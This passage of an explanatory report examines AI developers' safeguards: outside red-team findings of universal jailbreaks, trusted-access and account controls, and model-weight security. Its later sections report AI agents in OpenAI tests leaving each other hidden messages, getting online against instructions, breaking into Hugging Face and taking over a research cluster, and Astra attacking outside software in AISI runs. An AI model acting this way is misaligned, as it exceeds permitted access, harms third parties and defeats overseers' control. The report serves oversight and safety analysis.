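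These flaws threatened OpenAI's customers. They provide little evidence about whether a malicious customer could get help with a weapon, which was the main risk OpenAI considered when it found ChatGPT agent's safeguards sufficient. But they show that a release review can miss serious weaknesses and that a tester's first judgment of severity can be wrong.

### Anthropic's classifiers

AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, before and after release. They found multiple universal jailbreaks. One revealed such a fundamental weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than patching the individual flaw. The testers produced another with an automated system they had built, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defenses when it described the work in September 2025.

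Anthropic didn't publish how many jailbreaks the government testers found, how long each one took, or whether they were among the "small number" of jailbreaks mentioned in its May 2025 safeguards report. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the government's work came in time to affect the May finding, or how many weaknesses were found only afterward.

Even so, the testing had an effect. A company is unlikely to redesign its safeguards over a trivial finding. Anthropic also credited the government teams with finding flaws and with questioning its evidence and its assumptions about how fast it could respond.

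### GPT-5.5: a universal jailbreak in six hours

In spring 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final setup worked.

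AISI's own published evaluation of the model, as summarized in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, agrees with OpenAI's system card on the main points: the jailbreak covered all the queries, OpenAI updated its safeguards, and the configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the result. OpenAI deserves credit for including this in its card, but it did not explain there what the problem was or whether it later gave AISI a working version.

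Just after the card's passage on AISI, OpenAI describes separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers and reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns." That result doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, though a hurried reader could think it does. OpenAI doesn't state anywhere in its account of the cyber tests that the released safeguards stopped the attack AISI had found.

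OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It had some grounds for this, since many would-be attackers couldn't do what AISI's experts did in six hours, and OpenAI also relied on investigating suspicious accounts. OpenAI had changed the safeguards since the test, and the changes may have worked. But a criminal group could spend far longer than six hours on an attack, and OpenAI released the model without outside confirmation that it had blocked the attack that worked on every malicious cyber query in the test.

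OpenAI reported better results in biology. Expert red-teamers sometimes got GPT-5.5 itself to give prohibited help, but a separate classifier identified the most important jailbreaks. OpenAI says the final system blocked every high-severity jailbreak that the company had identified and verified.

### Astra's outside tests

OpenAI gave the four private organizations access to Astra through a special testing interface. It showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so the testers could look for weak points more systematically than a customer could. The organizations had tested earlier OpenAI models and already knew the company's policies and safeguards.

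OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity by first checking how much prohibited behavior it unlocked, and then how much of the model's ability remained. For hacking, OpenAI measured the remaining ability with ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test it also used in its own red-teaming. None of the four organizations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

This is encouraging, especially given how much the testers could see. But OpenAI did not publish how many hours they spent or how many lesser jailbreaks they found. OpenAI also chose to judge severity with ExploitBench, so a jailbreak that helped with attacks on industrial equipment but did little for browser exploits might not count as severe, even though OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial systems among the catastrophes its safeguards must prevent.

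SecureBio measured a refusal rate of 82.9% for Astra's biology safeguards, based on its own view of which requests the system should refuse. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, even without the product's additional safeguards. The two tests used different questions, and SecureBio may have wanted the model to refuse some requests that OpenAI allows. OpenAI also reports that SecureBio, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol earlier, observed that the answers the safeguards let through can vary substantially in risk. The gap between the two results therefore shows how much a result can depend on who writes the questions, but it doesn't prove that Astra gave dangerous help.

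Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection using 1,810 attacks from its competitions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's card doesn't report that UK AISI or CAISI tested Astra's misuse safeguards, and by late November AISI had not listed such a test among its red-team publications. Either body might have tested them privately, but the public has less evidence from government testers about these safeguards than it had about those of GPT-5.5, a model much weaker at hacking.

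AISI tested Astra's alignment, which OpenAI treats as the main protection against unauthorized actions. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI was still studying whether this affected the model's behavior.

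### Did the testers confirm the fixes?

A developer can replay a known attack to check that it no longer works. The developer will find it harder to judge whether a slightly different attack would succeed, and the people who found the original are well placed to test that. The table shows what the companies have published about such checks.

| Test | Serious weakness reported | Did the tester confirm the fix on the released version? |
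|---|---|---|
| AISI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology, May to August 2025 | Yes, including universal jailbreaks | Not reported; AISI retested successive versions and could still find universal attacks near the end |
| CAISI on ChatGPT agent, product security, July 2025 | Yes, two flaws | Not reported |
| AISI and CAISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Yes, including universal jailbreaks | Not reported, though both kept getting access to newer versions |
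| AISI on GPT-5.5, cyber, spring 2026 | Yes, one universal jailbreak | No, because of the configuration problem |
| Other outside red-teamers on GPT-5.5, cyber and biology, spring 2026 | Yes | OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked them, but not who checked |
| Four private organizations on Astra, 2026 | None that met OpenAI's criteria | No fix to confirm at that level of severity |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. It put particular effort into automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. The program is serious, but OpenAI still decides when a problem is fixed. For each major finding, a company could easily add a line to its system card stating whether the person who reported it had retried the attack on the final version.

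### Are the safeguards getting harder to break?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the best public figures. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system that worked as a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

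The 40-fold increase in six months is large, but it comes from comparing two systems, which is too few to establish a trend for the whole industry. AISI didn't name the systems, and they may have come from different companies. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

Protection varied just as much within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A company can therefore truthfully call its safeguards hard to break while referring only to the area where it has worked hardest. The six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards may mean that protection outside biology has improved, though the tests aren't directly comparable.

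More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

AISI also reported that the prohibited information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. This weakens a reassuring finding in Anthropic's 2025 report, where a small trial suggested that attackers who got past the classifiers were left with a much less useful model. AISI cautioned that getting the model to answer doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

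In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers develop similar tools, the number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure of safety, because an attack could take a lot of computing but very little of a person's time.

### Tests of capability by the same organizations

AISI, CAISI and private firms also test what models can do, often with the safeguards turned off, so the scores from those tests are not evidence about the safeguards.

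AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. In the capability tests, the model completed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks on average, and in two of ten attempts it finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Digital Watch notes that ordinary users may not have access to these abilities and that the simulations lacked active defenders. Still, the two kinds of test are most informative together, because they indicate what an attacker might gain and, through the six-hour jailbreak, how much work it took to get past the safeguards.

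Turning off safeguards for testing can have consequences. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope when it reviewed 122 runs of cyber tests in which models had internet access and no misuse filters. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The models failed to show restraint, but the tests did not measure how the disabled filters would have performed.

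CAISI's 2026 agreements also allow developers to supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes sense for studying national security risks. But when a company announces that CAISI has tested its model, CAISI may not have attacked the safeguards.

Some private testing also measured Astra's capabilities rather than its safeguards. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio measured Astra's biology skills with the production classifiers off and tested its refusals separately with safeguards on. OpenAI labels these tests clearly, but a list of outside evaluators that didn't say what each one tested would make the safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they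 were.

### Who decided what to test and what to publish

OpenAI supplied the malicious queries for AISI's test of GPT-5.5. This is practical because OpenAI knows exactly what its safeguards should block, but it also means that "all malicious cyber queries" covers only the dangers OpenAI thought to include. The universal jailbreak AISI found is still a damaging result. If AISI had found nothing, however, that would have been less reassuring than finding nothing with queries it had written itself.

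The developers have also controlled much of the public record. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the 2025 government tests on the same day, and NIST directed readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI's account included AISI's opinion that the safeguards had become much stronger. Both companies also described embarrassing failures, but they chose which ones to describe, and neither published a complete list with dates and severity ratings.

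UK AISI's own account of its findings can differ in emphasis from the developer's summary. OpenAI summarized AISI's alignment tests, including the simulated attacks, in its Astra card on September 3. On September 28, AISI added that Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention this comparison, and one of the card's headline claims is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI may not have finished the comparison by September 3. OpenAI updated other parts of the card on September 29 but recorded no change to its summary of AISI's tests.

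Government publications also have limits. AISI says its trends report is not meant to compare particular developers, so customers can't find out which system's safeguards failed in ten minutes. The UK government wrote in its announcement of the report that every system remained vulnerable to "some form of bypass," but AISI itself made the stronger statement that it had found a universal jailbreak for each one.

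### Could a finding have stopped a release?

No published description of these arrangements includes a power for testers to block a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 after a tester found a universal jailbreak, even though the tester had been unable to check the fix.

Timing can also limit a tester's influence. OpenAI was still running its latest wave of internal red-teaming on September 1, when it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It could have changed its mind before the release if the testers had found something alarming, but it had already committed itself publicly.

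Testers have more influence before a company decides whether to release a model. AISI's repeated attacks in 2025 led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before two launches, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its system. Cooperation probably made both changes possible, since companies would be reluctant to give prototypes and internal policies to an organization that might use them to block a product. But this arrangement leaves the release decision with the company that wants to release the model.

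At least one frontier model has gone offline because of outside findings, when the Amazon researchers' discovery led to export controls on Claude Fable 5. The model was already public by then, and the pressure came from the government's legal powers rather than from a testing agreement.

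## How do trusted access and account controls support the claim?

Developers can also reduce misuse by choosing who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. With trusted access, a company relaxes the model's safeguards for users it has vetted and keeps them strict for everyone else. If the vetted users won't misuse the model, the company doesn't have to show that refusals and classifiers would stop them.

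Trusted access is especially useful in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to attack it. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell the two apart, but a company that knows who is asking has a better chance of doing so.

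The argument holds only if the vetting identifies the right people, those people don't share their accounts or have them stolen, and banned users can't return under another name. The company also has to monitor trusted users, since some applicants will lie.

Even perfect vetting only addresses misuse by people. OpenAI's own researchers are presumably among its most trusted users, yet its models attacked Hugging Face during a test that the company ran with its production safeguards down (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI acknowledges that relaxing safeguards also increases the risk of a model acting harmfully on its own. It "strongly" encourages trusted users of its coding product to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, but doesn't require it.

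### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the month it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The program began with automated identity checks. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders.

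OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes the two current tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking patches. It gives members general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red adds specialized models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, for work such as developing exploits.

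OpenAI compared the access levels on a set of advanced requests, including ones about bypassing logins and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model for Red members, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. In one example, it agreed to provide a tool that gets around a Mac's password protections and decrypts the browser's cookies, which could be useful to a penetration tester or a thief.

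Anyone who breaks into a Red account can therefore get nearly all of this help just by asking. Blue looks much safer, but the 2.0% figure appears to describe plain requests rather than jailbreaks, which often work on GPT-5.6 Sol when its training is the only safeguard. A malicious Blue member with a good jailbreak would face few of the filters that normally back up the model's refusals. Some would remain, since OpenAI tells members on its support page that Daybreak does not remove every safeguard.

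Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They show a government ID and go through identity checks run by the vendor Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organizations apply separately, describing their work and accepting extra contract terms.

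OpenAI restricts its strongest models further. It planned to extend Astra's advanced security abilities from the first testers to Blue members, but by late November Blue members could still use Astra only with standard safeguards. Even Red members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialized model, and they must connect from internet addresses OpenAI approved in advance.

OpenAI did not give the number of members in its February or August announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether a few hundred people or many thousands can use a model that completes 95% of such requests.

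### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first.

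In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that expansion on June 2, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. It said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic appears to have managed this partly by giving up precision, since Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work along with attacks. Trusted access made that easier to accept, because at least some of the defenders whose work Fable 5 blocked could get help another way.

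Other defenders could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos models and split the program into three tiers. The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Evidence and checks | Users per organization |
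|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Proof of security work, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government; proof of authority to test such systems | Up to 25 |

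All tiers prohibit some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models. If all of the roughly 200 organizations joined and each filled all 25 of its seats, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access Anthropic offers under the program.

The program has also opened Mythos models to far more people. In April, only selected organizations could use one. By the autumn, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which keeps more of the classifiers on than the higher tiers do. Anthropic first aimed to answer applications within seven business days and later set a target of two days for this tier. Reviewers can check a passport in that time, but they have little time to investigate an applicant's work.

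Anthropic enforces some of the program's conditions with software. For example, if an organization on its developer platform exceeds its seat limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access. For other conditions, including background checks on Red Team users and limits on outgoing network traffic, Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it complies. Outsiders can't judge how reliable these statements are without knowing how often Anthropic audits them.

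### Exemptions in biology

OpenAI's program for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is smaller and less open about its rules. It is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it plans to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. OpenAI does not name the institutions or publish a list of required evidence comparable to Anthropic's for cybersecurity.

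Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biology classifiers since at least 2025. It has since said that recipients of its rare disease research grants may be exempted too. Vetted life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos models through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the biology safeguards, so a criminal who stole a penetration tester's account would still face them.

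### Stolen and shared accounts

OpenAI tightened its protection against account theft in stages. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* gave individuals using its most permissive cyber models until June 1, nearly four months after the program began, to adopt stronger sign-in methods. OpenAI then required a physical security key for all individual Daybreak accounts from September 1, though existing members had until October 1. The key stores a credential that a thief can't copy with a fake login page. Organizations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resist such attacks.

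A security key can't stop a member from deliberately sharing access, so OpenAI relies on its contract for that. Customers may give access only to their own staff who need it, must report suspected misuse immediately, and must compensate OpenAI if a third party brings a successful claim over misuse of their accounts. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares AI companies' vetting with the identity checks that US law requires of banks. But those laws made banks liable for what malicious customers did, whereas OpenAI's contract shifts much of the cost to the customer. Customers therefore have a strong reason to be careful, but OpenAI may have less reason to be careful itself.

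The contract would probably not deter someone who had lied to get access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application page for businesses, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. It argues that the checks meaningfully reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

OpenAI has also told members on its support page that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It asked the affected members to reapply and warned that it might not approve them. OpenAI did not state there how many accounts the issue affected, how long it lasted or whether it had let in people who should have failed the checks.

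### Can the companies see what trusted users do?

Monitoring matters more once the filters are off, and it depends partly on whether the company keeps records. Anthropic requires members of its cyber program to let it retain their data, and its default rules also require human review of automated warnings. The standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But an organization that already has an exemption from retention can keep that exemption for internal use, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run the automated checks on data the customer stores.

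Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not change a customer's retention settings. If OpenAI has agreed to store none of a customer's data, investigators who suspect misuse weeks later may have little to examine. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring these customers to set up an additional safety process before they can use it. Companies with sensitive code have good reasons to refuse retention, since a stored list of their unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief.

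Anthropic can reduce how much it has to trust users by limiting their control over the model. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from letting people steer the model directly. Customers of its scanning product can have Mythos 5 examine a codebase, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches and cannot ask for an exploit. This restriction is easier to defend than a judgment about someone's character. The list could still help someone who scanned code in order to attack it, and it isn't enough for red teams, who have to show that an attack works.

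### Controls on ordinary accounts

Most people never apply for special access, so companies also adjust safeguards based on how each account behaves. OpenAI uses a risk rating to decide which accounts get stricter refusals and closer monitoring. Its September announcement about Astra did not explain how it calculates this rating. Publishing the formula would help attackers, but OpenAI could report how often it uses the rating to flag accounts that its own testers use to simulate attacks.

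A risk rating also loses its value if a banned user can start again with a clean account. A ban is a minor inconvenience to a user who can replace the account in five minutes, but repeated bans could defeat a project that needs dozens of answers if each new account requires a new identity document and a week of waiting.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection or people opening new accounts after each ban. The totals can also include accounts banned for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The totals therefore provide very little evidence about severe harm.

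### The misuse that Anthropic caught

Threat reports are more informative because they describe individual cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. One account linked to Iran used Claude to analyze public data and recommend US naval targets. Anthropic banned the account, built new detection methods and passed intelligence to the authorities, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

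The biology cases show how people get around account controls. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through US computers and an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. When many people use Claude through one intermediary, Anthropic may not know who is making each request.

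One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. Someone doing the same work openly, from a supported country and under a real name, might have attracted less attention.

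The operations a company catches can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many there were in total. Twenty caught operations would be 95% of the total if there were 21, and 2% if there were 1,000. A rise in the number caught could mean that monitoring has improved or that misuse has grown. The people a company catches may also be less careful than the ones it misses.

A developer can get around this problem by creating cases it already knows about. For example, red-teamers can try to open accounts without being detected, as OpenAI's framework suggests. In its August announcement of Daybreak, OpenAI listed its access controls but gave no results from such tests.

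Red-teamers could test trusted access in a similar way, by setting up a fake security company and applying. Under Anthropic's rules, a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has the required security controls, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one redacted document from a recent job. A criminal in a hurry would struggle to assemble all this, but an intelligence agency probably could. If a company published how many fake applications its reviewers had rejected, outsiders would have some direct evidence about the vetting.

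### The case for wide access

Defenders have a strong argument for accepting some of this risk. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would need the best tools to prepare. OpenAI makes a similar case and reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control of a machine.

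The same results show what a malicious member could gain from this access. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that is still unpatched. Anthropic says the main constraint is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Giving more people the ability to find flaws may therefore help less than the totals suggest, unless software maintainers also get help with repairs.

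Keeping access narrow also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. In an earlier October version of its program rules, Anthropic said it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are reasonable, but a hospital's security team could be denied access because of the country it works in, even if nobody there would misuse the model.

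## What is disclosed about the security of models and research systems?

Vetting, monitoring and account bans don't stop someone who steals a model's weights, so a developer also has to show that it can prevent theft. Developers rarely include results from tests of this security in their safety documents, partly because the results could help a thief. However, OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of how its own models broke out of a test in July 2026.

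### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. It then defined five security levels, each the protection a company needs against the matching class. The table paraphrases the short definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

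| Level | Attacks that the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

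RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do, so a developer's claim that it can stop criminals has a firmer basis than a claim that it can stop a foreign government. The experts also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

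*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, compares the attackers at SL5 to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The group behind the draft consulted senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants to make SL5 achievable for AI companies by 2028 or 2029, which implies that no company has reached it yet.

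In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* rated every company below SL3. Companies have added protections since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND notes that the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that companies are secure.

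### Which thieves Anthropic planned for

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic named the attackers it intended to stop. They include hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some of its own employees, and state-backed hackers who attack many targets at once without developing new methods.

Anthropic excluded state-backed hackers who target it specifically, along with about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit unknown flaws. It expected testing to confirm that the model would not greatly increase these groups' ability to do harm. Excluding them is reasonable if they would keep a stolen model to themselves. But if they sold or leaked the weights, novices could run the model without the classifiers Anthropic relied on to stop them.

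The lower Anthropic's limit on outbound data is, the longer it would take to steal a model. Leading models take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, giving staff much more time to notice. Anthropic did not publish its limit, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude.

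Thiergart and colleagues want companies to enforce such limits on outbound data physically and to move anything larger on encrypted drives, but they acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. The limits also do little to protect research know-how, which takes up far less space than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a thief can pick up some of it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

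Anthropic's other measures are more conventional. Besides getting a second person's approval, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key and give a reason, and the access expires automatically. Company laptops block unapproved software. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of staff to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Most companies have such exceptions, but a thief needs only one that gives access to the model weights. Anthropic did not publish how many it had or whether any affected the weights. It estimated how often a public jailbreak would be available, but gave no similar estimate of the chance of theft.

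### The insider exclusion of May 14, 2025

Days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its security standard covers. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so a junior engineer who can request an hour's access counts. Insiders who have no such access and cannot request it are "basic," even if they are expert hackers.

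The excluded employees therefore have the best opportunity to steal the model. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without this exception, so a company can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

Given the timing, critics could argue that Anthropic lowered its standard because it was about to miss it. Anthropic gave no reason for the change or its timing in its public log entry, which referred readers to the policy's changelog for details. The company said in the policy that it would keep improving its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

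A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic had promised more in the old wording than it could prove. The company did have a defense against these employees, since the two-person rule applies to exactly the people who can request access, but after the change it no longer had to show that this defense was good enough. Anthropic could have settled the question by stating whether it would have met the old standard. A thief would have learned little from this, because the exclusion already shows where the protection is least certain.

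### What the other companies claim

OpenAI describes its security controls in two paragraphs of Astra's system card, where it names no class of attacker and gives no test results. The controls include restrictions on outbound data, tools that detect attempts to copy the weights, and a program to reduce insider risk. This list is consistent with almost any of RAND's security levels. In August, OpenAI had also announced stronger encryption and weight protection for Astra.

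xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing is clearer but comes with no more evidence. It would put the company at about SL3 if "attacker" includes its own staff. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection against theft but lets the company waive it when it decides to release a model's weights.

| Company and document | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Evidence given |
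|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (May 2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state-backed attacks | Insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights; targeted state-backed attacks; about ten other highly capable groups | Named certifications and the share of staff working on security; audits and penetration tests mentioned without detailed results |
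| OpenAI, Astra system card (September 2026) | None named in the security section | None named in the security section | A list of controls, without test results |
| xAI, Grok 4 model card (August 2025) | Motivated attackers without state backing | State-backed attackers, by implication | None for the claim |

Anthropic's account is the most specific of the three, but it is more than a year old and describes a standard the company has since replaced. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to secure its weights better, so it evidently didn't consider its existing protection good enough for that model.

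### How OpenAI's models escaped from a test

Security safeguards also have to protect against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself outside the company as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to it. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, showed how such a threat could arise.

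OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security breach that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Copies of the models, working as separate agents, were supposed to solve their tasks alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions and obtained a limited amount of private data. One internal research model was responsible for most of the attack.

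Many agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answer, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Others recognized that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

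OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was leaving messages and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious these findings were. They fixed the problem they could see and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were communicating and online again. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm eight days later, by which time the agents were taking over one of the company's own research clusters.

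Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It later published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore have an account from the victim as well as from OpenAI. If someone copied a company's model weights, there might be no outside victim to notice or disclose the theft.

### Which safeguards were missing, and what OpenAI changed

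OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. It left out the instructions, classifiers and automatic review of risky actions that customers' versions have. It also did not run the monitors that read a model's reasoning, though it used them for many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced employees' and programs' standing permissions, and began using its own models to simulate attacks on its defenses.

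OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have up to 30 more minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. So even if OpenAI meets its target, up to an hour could pass before anyone stops an agent. That is much better than eight days, but a model that can hack without human help could do a lot of damage in an hour.

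### Would OpenAI's normal safeguards have prevented the attack?

When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it also said it believed, "based on retrospective testing," that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The claim supports OpenAI's case for release by suggesting that the attack happened only because OpenAI had left those safeguards off.

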